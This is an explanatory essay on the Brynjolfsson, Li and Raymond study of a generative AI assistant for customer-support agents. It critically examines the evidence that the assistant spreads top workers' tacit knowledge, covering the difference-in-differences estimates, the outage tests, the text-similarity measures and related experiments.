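# Lindsey Raymond on generative AI as a channel for top workers' tacit knowledge

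## The claim and the study behind it

An AI system that learns from the chats of customer-support agents may pick up practices that the best agents cannot fully put into words, and may pass them on to weaker and newer colleagues through the replies it suggests. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) offer this explanation for results at a large American software company. After the company's support agents got an AI assistant, they solved about 15 percent more customer problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most.

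Raymond has been an assistant professor at MIT since 2026, with a post spanning economics, computer science and the Schwarzman College of Computing. She spent the previous two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research. The study dates from her doctoral years at MIT's Sloan School of Management and is the third chapter of her thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Algorithms, Markets, and Organizations* (Raymond, 2024). The study and its argument are joint work with Danielle Li of MIT and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who both sat on her thesis committee.

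### Tacit and codified knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what someone has already written down as facts or steps, such as a manual, a help page or a script for resetting a password.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) applied Polanyi's remark to computers and jobs and gave the paradox its name. A programmer has to spell out every step of a task, so work that relies on tacit knowledge is hard to program. Wladawsky-Berger (2014), in a summary of Autor's paper, adds that tacit knowledge is also hard to teach, and that people learn it best through personal contact and practice. A support center offers little of either. Agents work alone,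 and before they had the assistant, their on-the-job training came mostly from a short weekly session with a manager, who could review only a few of their chats.

The paper's example of what top agents do differently is that they ask more questions to diagnose the problem before they offer a fix. This takes time at the start of a chat but saves more time later, because they less often start solving the wrong problem. The paper presents this as a fact about the job and does not measure it in its data.

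The example is awkward for a claim about tacit knowledge because it fits in a sentence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite "you need to ask more questions at the beginning" as advice that a good manager could give but busy managers often don't. The judgment about which question to ask a particular customer, and when to stop asking, might be truly tacit. An assistant could spread both knowledge that top agents cannot put into words and knowledge that they could explain but nobody has written down, and the study doesn't show how much of each it spread. The practical result for a new agent may be the same, but only the first kind bears on Polanyi's paradox.

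### Why examples can stand in for rules

In slides for a September 2024 talk, Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the technical idea by contrasting machine learning with conventional programming. A conventional program applies a set of instructions f to inputs X to compute outputs Y. Machine learning infers f from many pairs of X and Y. Nobody has to know f beforehand or be able to read it afterward.

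A language model can be trained on millions of examples from support chats, each pairing the conversation so far with the agent's next message. Training on these pairs alone would teach it to imitate the average agent. But the records also show who handled each chat and how it ended, so a developer can push the model toward messages from chats that went well. In a November 2023 revision, which states the idea most fully, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a model that learns to predict good outcomes may implicitly identify what separates high performers from low ones, "including subtleties rooted in tacit knowledge." They give the everyday example of an email refusing an employee a raise, which a model will write in a professional and conciliatory tone even though no programmer ever defined "conciliatory."

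This reasoning shows that the transfer is possible, but it leaves open whether the patterns a model finds are the ones that make chats succeed. A phrase can be common in successful chats because it helps customers or only because good agents happen to use it, and training on outcomes rewards the phrase in either case.

### How the assistant works

The developer, which the authors call the AI firm, began with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a large set of customer chats labeled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long the chat took. Chats by top performers counted for more in this training. The authors list hard-to-quantify behaviors that the firm hoped to capture this way, including asking a clarifying question at the right time, calming a tense exchange and explaining something complicated in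 simple terms.

A further round of training favored replies that showed empathy, pointed to suitable technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. The authors compare this to a method in which human raters rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rank highly.

During a chat, the assistant gives the agent suggested replies and links to the company's internal technical documentation. It learned to suggest cheerful promises of help, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap," which tended to accompany good outcomes in the training data. Only the agent sees the suggestions, and the agent may send, edit or ignore them. The assistant offers nothing on topics with too little training data.

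The assistant gives agents several things at once. Some of its suggestions may come from the habits of top performers. The links it provides are codified knowledge, delivered faster than an agent could search for it. The empathetic wording reflects the AI firm's preferences as well as agents' practice, and GPT-3 could write fluent English before it was trained on support chats. The rollout included no version without the extra weight on top performers, so the study measures only the combined effect. The argument that the assistant spreads tacit knowledge therefore has to rest on the pattern of the results.

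### Four premises and what they predict

The authors do not lay their argument out formally, but it needs four premises, and each one implies something that data could contradict.

1. Top agents have effective practices that they cannot fully state. If so, agents with the same job, the same manuals and the same coaching should still differ widely in output, and written advice alone should not close the gap.
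2. The model captures those practices from the chats. Its suggestions should then resemble the messages of top agents more than those of average agents, and should be most useful where it has seen enough examples of a problem that the agent has not.
3. Other agents adopt the practices from the suggestions. Their writing should move toward that of top agents after they get the assistant. If they learn the practices and do not just copy text, some of the benefit should survive when the assistant is down.
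4. Adoption raises those agents' output. Agents who follow more suggestions should gain more, and gains should be large for weak and new agents and close to zero for those who already work this way.

The study's results mostly suggest that new agents improve faster, agents who follow the suggestions more gain more, weak and strong agents come to write more alike, and the most skilled agents gain almost nothing. None of these patterns is unique to tacit knowledge, though. An assistant that supplied only good manners and the right help page would also help beginners most. So the premises about top agents and about the model need separate support, beyond the evidence that the assistant works.

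### The data and the rollout

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. The authors don't name it in their main text, though a prompt in the appendix mentions Intuit's support team. The company's agents answer technical questions by chat. Sessions average 40 minutes, and most of that time goes to working out what is wrong. Each chat goes to whichever agent is free, so strong agents do not get easier customers.

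The data cover about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these agents, 1,636 used the assistant at some point, handling 1.2 million chats with it. About 89 percent of all the agents were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines.

A small pilot took place in August 2020, and most of the rollout followed in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. The rollout was gradual because each agent first had to take a three-hour online class, which only two employees of the AI firm taught, and because the company had budgeted for a limited number of users. Managers decided when each agent took the class. According to the AI firm's staff, managers sent members of the same team to different classes so that customer service would not suffer. The average team had 5 percent of its active agents on the assistant in October 2020 and 70 percent by January 2021.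 In the months between, some agents had the assistant while colleagues doing the same job in the same office did not, and the study uses that difference.

### The average gain

The main measure of productivity is resolutions per hour, the number of customer problems that an agent solves in an hour. It is the product of two quantities. Before they had the assistant, agents who later received it handled about 2.4 chats an hour, often more than one at a time, and solved 82 percent of them:

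0.82 × 2.4 ≈ 1.97 resolutions per hour

(The paper's appendix describes the calculation as a division, but only multiplication gives the reported average.)

To estimate what the assistant added, the authors use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change among agents who get the tool with the change over the same months among agents who do not yet have it. Suppose one group rises from 2.0 to 2.5 resolutions per hour after it gets the assistant, while the other rises from 1.7 to 1.9 without it. The estimated effect is 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3. The equation does this for all agents and months together:

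yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the output of agent i in month t. δₜ absorbs whatever affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season, and αᵢ absorbs each agent's fixed level of ability. Xᵢₜ accounts for tenure, the number of months the agent has actively worked in the job, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. AIᵢₜ equals 1 if the agent has the assistant that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of having it. The estimate is causal only if, without the assistant, output would have changed in parallel for agents who received it and agents who didn't.

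Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate β, the effect of the assistant, at 0.30 resolutions per hour, or 15 percent of the 1.97 baseline. The estimate is 0.47 with controls for month and location alone. It drops to 0.37 after controlling for fixed differences between agents, and to 0.30 after also controlling for tenure. The decline suggests that the agents who received the assistant differed from the rest beforehand. They were solving 2.0 problems an hour before they got it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never did.

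Nearly all of the average gain is in speed. Agents handled 0.37 more chats an hour and finished each one 3.7 minutes sooner, while the share of problems solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points and customer satisfaction stayed flat. Better diagnosis would shorten chats, as the paper's account of top agents implies, but so would less typing.

The estimate also draws on fewer agents than the headline sample. The outside contractors who employ many of the agents did not consistently record whether problems were solved, and the regressions for resolutions per hour cover 2,163 agents.

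The size of the estimated effect depends a good deal on method. The standard regression can go wrong when the effect differs between early and late adopters or grows over time, because it partly compares agents who have just received the tool with agents who already had it. Econometricians have developed several estimators to deal with this, and Raymond and her coauthors tried four of them along with two other checks.

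| Method | Gain in resolutions per hour | Approximate gain in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 0.30 | 15 |
| de Chaisemartin–D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 11 |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 25 |
| Sun–Abraham | 0.52 | 26 |
| Borusyak–Jaravel–Spiess | 0.58 | 29 |
| Timing of the team's first adopter | 0.55 | 28 |
| Pilot agents only | 0.20 | 10 |

"Generative AI at Work" describes the results of its alternative estimators as similar. Each estimate shows a benefit from the assistant, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. "About 15 percent" is a fair summary of the main regression but rather too precise for the evidence as a whole.

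The main estimate would be too high if managers gave the assistant first to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Raymond and her coauthors predicted each agent's start date from the date the first member of that agent's team got access, which removes the manager's choice within the team from the comparison. The estimate rose to 0.55, mainly because this method also finds a clear increase in the share of problems solved. This suggests that favoritism within teams did not inflate the main estimate, but managers or executives could still have started with the more promising teams.

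A randomized trial would settle the matter, and the pilot was nearly one. The company randomly assigned about 50 agents, roughly half of them to the assistant. But the researchers could not find out who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 pilot users with all agents who did not yet have the tool. The gain of 0.20 is statistically significant and in line with the low end of the other estimates, though without the original control group it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

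### How the wording of the claim changed

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond have grown more careful about the mechanism. Their first abstract, from April 2023, reported "suggestive evidence" that the model "disseminates the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers" (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond 2023). In the full text from that month, they went further and proposed that highly skilled agents gain little because the suggestions capture knowledge already present in their behavior. They also wrote that generative AI has the potential to move past Polanyi's paradox.

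By November 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had replaced "potentially tacit knowledge" in the abstract with "best practices," a phrase that also covers codified practices. In the introduction, they still wrote "we argue" before the claim that such systems work by capturing and spreading the behavior of the most productive agents. A year later, they had revised that passage to infer this from who gained, writing that the results indicated that generative AI systems "may be capable of" it. In the abstract of the 2025 journal article, they write that the assistant "facilitates worker learning" and do not mention the spread of anyone's knowledge.

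The idea remains in the body of the final text, which describes training that helps the model pick out the successful behaviors of top performers, "including those they tacitly apply," and treats exposure to those agents' best practices as a likely reason why weaker agents gain. A weaker result does not explain the change, because the main estimate was 0.30 resolutions per hour in both November 2023 and November 2024. The headline figure moved from 14 to 15 percent only because Raymond and her coauthors began to divide by the average before the assistant arrived instead of the average over the whole period.

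## How new agents learn faster with the assistant

New agents gained far more from the assistant than experienced ones did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped agents by their tenure when they got access and estimated how much each group's resolutions per hour rose. The increase was 0.71 for agents in their first month, 0.39 for those with one or two months of tenure, 0.36 for three to six months and 0.34 for seven to twelve. For agents with more than a year, it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Unlike agents as a whole, the newest ones also solved a larger share of problems and got higher satisfaction scores from customers.

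The paper describes the gain from the assistant as declining steadily with experience. The three middle estimates are too close together to support that, given standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07. The pattern looks more like a large gain at the start, a level stretch for most of the first year, and no gain after that.

Agents with two months of tenure and agents with ten gained similar amounts from the assistant, although the company considers agents to be in training for their first two months and "very experienced" after six. If the assistant only taught agents sooner what they all pick up in time, those with ten months of tenure should have gained much less. The similar gains suggest that it also supplied something agents do not learn on their own within a year. That could be top agents' habits, which would support the argument about tacit knowledge, or ready-made sentences that save typing.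 Agents with two years of tenure gained nothing, which counts against the typing explanation, since saved typing should help them too. But around 60 percent of agents in the industry leave each year, so those who stay that long may be unusual in other ways.

The 0.71 estimate for first-month agents may well be too high. The regression compares each agent's output before and after getting the assistant, and agents who get it in their first month have at most a few weeks of earlier work, when output is lowest. Agents improve quickly after that with or without help. Controls for months of tenure would remove this ordinary improvement, but it is unclear whether the regression included them. The note to the graph of these results lists such controls, while the equation and the table of estimates do not.

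The estimates don't cleanly separate tenure from skill. The regression includes a control for each agent's skill at the time of access, but it has no effect on the estimates because that value is fixed and the regression already accounts for every fixed difference between agents. New agents may gain more partly because they tend to be less skilled.

### Three experience curves

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also plot average resolutions per hour against tenure for three groups. All three start near 1.8.

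- Agents who never got the assistant improve slowly and reach about 2.5 after eight to ten months.
- Agents who had it from the start reach 2.5 after two months and pass 3 after five.
- Agents who got it in their fifth month follow the first group until then. After that they speed up and climb like the second group.

In the second curve, the agents with the assistant start level with the others and pull further ahead over several months. This suggests they are learning something, since a tool that only made everyone's work faster would raise output from the first day. They could be learning the job or learning to use the assistant.

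These curves are raw averages and are weaker evidence than the regressions, partly because managers chose who got access and may have favored new hires who looked promising. The equal starting points suggest that the groups did not differ much in ability on arrival, but they don't show how fast each group would have improved without the assistant.

The groups also started work at different times. Agents who had the assistant from their first month mostly joined after the rollout began in the fall of 2020, many in slots that opened when other users left. These agents reached their third and fourth months around the 2021 tax season. Many agents in the comparison group had started earlier, when the mix of customer problems was different. Unlike the regressions, the curves don't compare agents within the same calendar month.

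Attrition could also affect the curves, because each point averages only the agents still working at that tenure. By the paper's estimate, about 25 percent of agents with less than six months of tenure left in a given month. At that rate, only one in ten would remain after eight months, so a curve could rise just because weak agents quit. But this probably doesn't explain the gap between the curves. Newer agents with the assistant were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave, so their group may have kept more of its weak members, which would lower its average.

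Agents without the assistant averaged 1.7 resolutions per hour as a group, which is below the lowest point on their curve. The curve may cover only some of these agents, or those with longer tenure may have done worse. The authors do not explain the difference.

The third group is the most persuasive because the same agents improve faster once they get the tool. But the curve would bend the same way if a manager had picked agents just as they were starting to improve. The curves are best read as an illustration of the regression results, and the gap between them is probably wider than the tool's true effect.

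### Who follows the suggestions

If the suggestions convey good practice, agents who follow more of them should gain more. The AI firm measures adherence as the share of suggestions that an agent copies or closely matches in typing, leaving out messages without a suggestion. Average adherence was 38 percent, and the middle half of the monthly averages fell between 23 and 50 percent. The spread was about as wide within a single team as across the whole company, so it does not come from some offices promoting the tool harder than others.

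Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided agents into fifths by how closely they followed the assistant's suggestions in the first month and estimated the gain for each group. The gains, from the lowest fifth to the highest, were 0.21, 0.23, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.43 resolutions per hour, or about 11 to 22 percent of the average before the assistant arrived. The link between adherence and improvement was clearest for speed and noisier for the share of problems solved and for customer satisfaction.

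Agents who ignored most suggestions gained half as much as those who followed the most. Some may have read a suggestion and put the idea in their own words. Others may have used the links to technical documents, which the adherence measure does not count. Those documents contain codified knowledge, so any gain from them is not evidence that the assistant spreads tacit practices.

Adherence is also an imperfect measure of influence because an agent who would have typed the suggested sentence anyway counts as following it. High adherence can therefore mean either that the assistant changed what the agent wrote or that the agent already wrote like the assistant.

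Raymond and her coauthors raise two objections to their own findings. Agents who follow suggestions may be improving for other reasons, such as being more motivated. The suggestions may also happen to work best for those agents, in which case getting others to follow more of them would help less than the figures imply.

They respond by tracking how often agents followed the suggestions over time. The third of agents with the lowest initial adherence started below 20 percent and reached more than one and a half times their starting rate by the fifth month, which would be surprising if the suggestions were of little use to them. The third with the highest initial adherence stayed just above 50 percent. Agents with over a year of tenure began at 30 percent and those with under three months at 37 percent, and the two groups converged after five months. Individual agents increased their adherence,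 so the rise does not come only from skeptics quitting.

Some of this rise would have happened anyway, because the bottom third after one month includes agents whose use was unusually low that month and would drift back toward the average. But the same effect should have pulled the top third down, and it held steady, so the increase in use seems to be real.

It is less clear why adherence increased. Agents may have found that the suggestions worked with customers, that accepting one took less effort than writing a response, or both. Adherence also rose among highly skilled agents, who gained little from the tool, which suggests that convenience played a part. The reply makes it less likely that selection explains everything, but it can't show how much of the difference between 0.21 and 0.43 comes from following suggestions.

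### Learning or dependence

An agent can solve more problems with the assistant without having learned anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this to following GPS directions, which teaches people less about finding their way than using a map does. If agents depended on the assistant in this way, they would do worse without it, perhaps worse than before they had it, whereas if they had learned from it, they would keep some of the gain.

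"Generative AI at Work" suggests that agents could learn by trying what the assistant recommends and seeing how customers react. For example, a suggestion may prompt an agent to show more enthusiasm than usual, or to stop and recap the conversation. People usually pick up tacit knowledge in a similar way, by practice and example. Agents who skip a suggestion don't see how the customer would have reacted to it, which is a reason to expect more learning among agents with high adherence.

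The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, which let Raymond and her coauthors test whether agents had learned from it. On September 10, 2020, for instance, a software engineer ran a load test that crashed the system. Normally 30 to 40 percent of chats have no suggestions, but that morning the share rose to almost 100 percent. The researchers used the AI firm's reports on its largest outages to find the affected periods, then compared the length of chats in those periods with the length of chats before agents had the assistant.

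Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond report that agents finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before adoption even when the assistant was down, and that the benefit grew with exposure. Agents with high initial adherence to its suggestions sped up, while those with low adherence did not. They conclude that the gains partly reflect "durable worker learning." In the November 2023 abstract, they had written only that the assistant "may lead to worker learning," and the estimates in the appendix fit that earlier wording better.

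The appendix table has a separate estimate for each period before and after adoption, but the length of a period is not given. The text refers to months, while the matching graph is in weeks. The periods cannot be months, because the table covers twelve periods after adoption and the data end ten months after the pilot began. The table below therefore treats them as weeks. Each figure is the average change in minutes over one of four stretches of time, relative to the last week before adoption. The average chat lasted 42 minutes.

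| Weeks from adoption | Assistant working | Outage, all agents | Outage, high adherence | Outage, low adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 before | +0.3 | +1.8 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| 5 to 2 before | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| 0 to 5 after | −4.4 | −1.6 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| 6 to 12 after | −3.8 | −5.5 | −6.4 | −3.0 |

In the first six weeks after adoption, chats during outages were about as long as before, and in the following weeks they were shorter. But the time saved did not grow steadily. The estimated saving peaks at about eight or nine minutes between the sixth and ninth weeks and falls to two minutes, statistically indistinguishable from zero, by the twelfth. The authors illustrate the growth by comparing an outage one month after adoption with one after three months, but the estimates for weeks four and twelve are almost the same. Only three of the thirteen weekly estimates reach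 a 15 percent saving, the low end of the authors' range.

The estimates are also imprecise because outage chats are rare. The standard errors run from 1.4 to 3.7 minutes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 when the assistant was working. The regression includes only about 3,600 more chats than agents without the assistant handled. There could be more outage chats than that if some other chats were dropped for missing data, but the remaining counts in the table imply no more than about 20,000. Agents with the assistant handled nearly 1.2 million chats in all.

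A more serious problem is that agents were already speeding up before they got the assistant. The positive figures for that period mean that chats were longer two months before adoption than just before it. The decline is steepest in the high-adherence group. If these trends had continued in a straight line, they would account for roughly half of the later reduction in chat time among all agents and about three-quarters of it among those with high adherence. Nobody knows whether they would have continued. But the estimates already allow for ordinary improvement with tenure, so something else was making these agents faster.

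The contrast between high and low adherence is even less reliable. In the low-adherence group, outage chats were nine minutes longer in the week of adoption than before it, and significantly shorter in two later weeks, by eight and nine minutes. There is no estimate for the first and second weeks after adoption, apparently because these agents had no outage chats then. Taken at face value, this group improved by ten minutes between the earlier and later weeks, more than the high-adherence group did. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents who deviate from the suggestions learn nothing, though the data are too sparse to support the opposite claim.

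The high-adherence and low-adherence groups also have different comparison groups. According to the graph's note, the analysis leaves out agents who never got the assistant. But the high-adherence regression has 1.2 million chats, which is possible only if it includes those agents, while the low-adherence regression has 324,000, too few to include them.

From the sixth week on, agents saved more time on average when the assistant was down than when it was working. Learning alone would explain this only if reading the suggestions slowed agents down. Chance or a difference in the chats is a more likely explanation, and the authors acknowledge that customers may have brought different problems during outages. Some agents who had signed in before a crash also kept receiving suggestions, so the assistant may have helped with a few of the "outage" chats.

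Even with better data, the test could support only a limited conclusion, because it measures how long chats lasted and not whether they solved the problem, which the company recorded only as a monthly figure for each agent. A chat may be short because the agent found the fault quickly or because the customer gave up. Chats also get shorter when an agent handles fewer of them at once. An outage of a few hours cannot show whether a skill would last for months.

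Among all agents, there was no statistically significant slowdown during outages in any week after adoption, which offers some reassurance that they had not become worse than before at working without the assistant. The evidence that they had become better is suggestive at most, and it doesn't show what they might have learned. Remembering a stock phrase or the location of a help page would also make an agent faster in an outage, and neither is tacit knowledge.

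### Learning from AI feedback without live help

A later field study avoids the problem of dependence because its AI system assisted trainers, not agents. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (2025), Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues studied 147 agents who answered calls at a large European financial company. Each agent had a one-on-one session with a trainer about every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by listening to three of the agent's calls. From May 2023 in two teams and July in two more, they instead received an AI analysis of every call, with data on its topic, the customer's hold time and the agent's way of speaking. Trainers could show agents parts of the analysis, but agents had no direct access to it and no AI help during calls.

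Average call time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9 percent. Fouarge and colleagues point out that this is close to the 8.5 percent drop in chat time with the live assistant. Newer agents again gained more, with their call time falling 17 percent, compared with 7 percent for longer-serving agents. Newer agents spent less time with customers on hold and got better at topics they had found difficult. Longer-serving agents mostly spoke more concisely, using fewer filler words and hedges such as "maybe." Customer satisfaction rose slightly.

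Since nobody was prompting these agents, their improvement had to come from what they had learned. This is clearer evidence of learning than the outage test. But the sessions continued throughout, so the study does not show whether agents would keep their skills once the feedback stopped. The company also introduced the system by team, and with only five teams, each with its own trainer, one trainer's good year could affect the result.

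The study also complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. The company had defined every category in the analysis beforehand, and the AI system did not look for patterns itself. The trainers, former agents who decided what to pass on, may have added know-how that no category captured. But the 2023 change was in the supply of codified feedback, and with it newer agents improved more than twice as much as experienced ones. Codified feedback alone may therefore be enough to produce a large gain among beginners.

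## What the chat text shows about whose practices are spreading

If the assistant passes on the habits of top agents, weaker agents should start to write like them. Productivity figures can't test this, because agents will finish more chats whether they learn a better way to diagnose faults or find the right help page sooner. So Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared what agents wrote to customers before and after they got the assistant.

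### How the authors compare texts

The authors measured the overall resemblance between conversations rather than counting set phrases, such as promises of help, because a list of phrases would miss tacit knowledge.

A small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns each conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts that are close in meaning or style get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity scores how well the directions of two vectors, a and b, agree:

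cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means the texts are unrelated.

In the paper's example, the question "Can you help me with logging in?" scores 0.68 against another that asks why a login has failed. The two questions share no words, so the score reflects their common subject. They score high even though one is a polite request and the other is closer to a complaint. The measure seems to depend heavily on what a chat is about and perhaps less on how the agent handles it, so it might barely capture an agent's good sense of when to ask a question.

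The paper is also unclear about whose words the vectors represent. The main text describes a comparison of what agents wrote, but the appendix describes vectors for "agent-customer conversations," which would give the customer's problem even more influence on the scores. By default, the model reads only about the first 200 words of a text, so if long chats were not split into pieces, the scores mostly compare how chats begin.

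### Three changes in how agents write

The first comparison is between each agent's chats and the same agent's chats from the month before adopting the assistant. Before adoption, the similarity score held steady at 0.67. Afterward it fell by about half a standard deviation, which is only a few hundredths, since the graph's whole scale runs from 0.62 to 0.68. The drop is still evidence that the assistant did more than help agents type the same messages faster.

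Agents in the bottom fifth of a skill index departed further from their earlier text than agents in the top fifth did, after controls for tenure and calendar month. The index averages an agent's rank within the employer on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months.

The two groups also came to write more alike. The average similarity between the top and bottom fifths rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the assistant and stayed at 0.55 among those without it. "Generative AI at Work" calls this narrowing substantial because even a high-skill agent's own chats from before and after adoption have a similarity of only 0.67. Measured against that 0.67, the assistant closed half of the gap.

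Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the text analysis is "only suggestive," because agents' messages also change when customers bring different problems. This is a serious concern for the first result but less so for the third, because strong and weak agents get much the same mix of customers, and agents without the assistant did not converge.

The third result has a different problem. The authors sorted agents without the assistant into skill groups every month, but sorted those with it only once, when they got access. Someone who ranked in the bottom fifth after a few bad months may later be an average agent. Groups sorted only once therefore tend to grow more alike over time, even without a new tool, while groups sorted every month do not. Some of the rise from 0.55 to 0.61 could come from this difference, and the paper has no comparison that sorts both sets of agents the same way.

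### Convergence on what?

The rise in cosine similarity from 0.55 to 0.61 means that the chat text of weak and top agents became more alike, but it doesn't show whether one group changed or both did. Weak agents may have moved toward the style of top agents, or both groups may have moved toward the assistant's own style.

Weak agents' writing changed more than top agents' did, so it is unlikely that the two groups became more similar mainly because top agents changed. Both groups may still have moved toward the assistant's style, with weak agents changing more because they started further from it. Copying alone would be enough to produce this pattern. Agents follow more than a third of the suggestions they see, so both groups' chats contain sentences from the same source, which raises the similarity score even if nobody has learned anything.

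A sharper test would compare weak agents' chats from before and after the assistant was introduced, on the same topics, with top agents' chats from before it. If the weak agents' later chats were more similar to those of the top agents, they would have moved toward what top agents were already doing. It would help to make the same comparison with average agents' old chats and with replies from a GPT-3 model without the support training. If weak agents moved just as far toward either of these, the result would not show that top agents' practices in particular were spreading. Leaving out messages that agents copied from the assistant would help separate learning from pasting.

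Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report this test in the November 2024 paper. They also do not compare the assistant's suggestions with top agents' earlier messages, which would be the most direct check on whether the model captured those agents' practices. Their data include the text of each message and the assistant's output for it, so they had the material for both.

### Better English

Much of the convergence could simply be a matter of language. About 80 percent of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were American. The researchers had Google's language model Gemini score agents' messages from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how likely it was that a native speaker of American English had written them. "Have a blessed day," a common sign-off among Filipino agents, is correct English, but most American agents wouldn't write it.

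The assistant raised the native-fluency score by 0.25 points, a large change because scores were already high and close together, with the middle half between 4.26 and 4.65 before adoption. The gain was 0.25 in the Philippines and 0.16 in the United States. Comprehensibility rose by 0.24 points overall. The messages that Gemini scored include text taken from the assistant, so these gains are evidence that customers received better English, but not that agents had learned it.

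Fluency is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since native speakers rarely know the rules behind an idiom. But millions of people have it, not just the company's best agents, and GPT-3 was already fluent before the support training. An assistant could therefore spread tacit knowledge and make weak and strong agents write more alike without passing on anything from the top performers. The study does not estimate how much of the gain in output comes from better English.

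### Rare problems and written documentation

The assistant saved time on every kind of problem, but not equally. The authors used Gemini to sort chats by topic and grouped the topics by how common they were. On payroll, taxes and account access, which make up half of all chats, agents finished about 10 percent faster. The saving was 14 percent on topics between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity, and 11 percent on the rarest tenth.

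Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to two opposing forces. Agents already know how to reset a password, so help with common problems adds little, while the model has too few training examples of the rarest problems to help much. The evidence is stronger for the first half of this explanation. The difference between moderately rare and common topics is nearly three times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, but the drop for the rarest topics is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be chance.

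The assistant also saved more time on problems an agent had less experience with. With a topic's overall frequency held constant, it cut chat time by 15 percent on the problems an agent had met least often and by 10 percent on those the agent had met most often. This is consistent with the assistant giving agents the benefit of colleagues' experience with the same problems.

One would also expect this from a good search tool. The authors say that the assistant's links to technical documentation may be especially valuable when an agent would otherwise have to look for an answer. Those documents are codified knowledge, while a colleague's unwritten knack for spotting the cause of an unusual error would be tacit. The time savings don't show which kind of knowledge helped, and the study doesn't estimate the effect of the links separately.

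Most of the saving is also common to all topics, since agents saved at least 10 percent even on the problems they knew best. Rarity therefore accounts for only about a third of the saving on unfamiliar problems, and the rest could reflect better questions, smoother English or less typing. The sorting by topic is rough, and three human reviewers all chose the same topic for only 30 of 100 sampled chats. Sorting errors usually make differences between groups look smaller, so the true effect of rarity may be larger.

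### The missing comparison

The most serious gap in the argument is that it includes no test of a model trained without extra weight on top performers' chats. A model that learned equally from all agents could produce the same pattern, because the typical reply across a whole workforce leaves out most individual mistakes. Such a reply would be a real improvement for a weak agent but of little use to a strong one.

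A tool can even narrow gaps between workers without learning from anyone in the same job. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who either do a task themselves or hand it to a machine, and find that the effect on inequality depends partly on the workers' skill relative to the machine's. Suppose three workers would score 1, 2 and 3 on a task, and the tool would score 2.5. If each uses the tool only when it is better, they score 2.5, 2.5 and 3. Whatever the tool learned from, the weakest worker gains most, the strongest gains nothing, and the two weaker ones now hand in the same text. In many versions of the model, further improvement in the technology eventually widens the gaps again.

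Experiments with general-purpose models suggest that this happens in practice. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. Nobody had trained that model on the work of the firm's best consultants. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that, on a set of product-development tasks, consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31 percent and those in the upper half by 11 percent.

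*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,174 adults worked on a general business problem that required no specialist knowledge. AI helped the less educated participants most, although there were no star colleagues whose habits they could have picked up. The paper's preferred explanation is that AI simplifies the task, so people need less expertise to do it well.

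Later researchers have sometimes treated the support study's explanation as a finding. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, argues that AI narrows gaps either when it provides expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good for the task. The paper puts the support assistant in the first category, stating that the assistant "transmitted [successful agents'] practices to novices." The published evidence fits the second category about as well.

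### When novices edit good advice

An experiment at IG Group, a British trading company, shows how a good suggestion can fail to produce a good result. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, asked employees to outline and then write an article of the kind that the company's web analysts produce, some with help from a custom AI tool. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports that 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists took part, and that graders marked their work out of 5.

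| Group, with AI | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With the tool, everyone produced outlines of about the same quality. In writing, the marketing staff matched the analysts, but the technology staff fell about 13 percent short of them. The groups are small, and only some of the 12 analysts had the tool, so the near-ties are weak evidence that the groups perform equally well with it.

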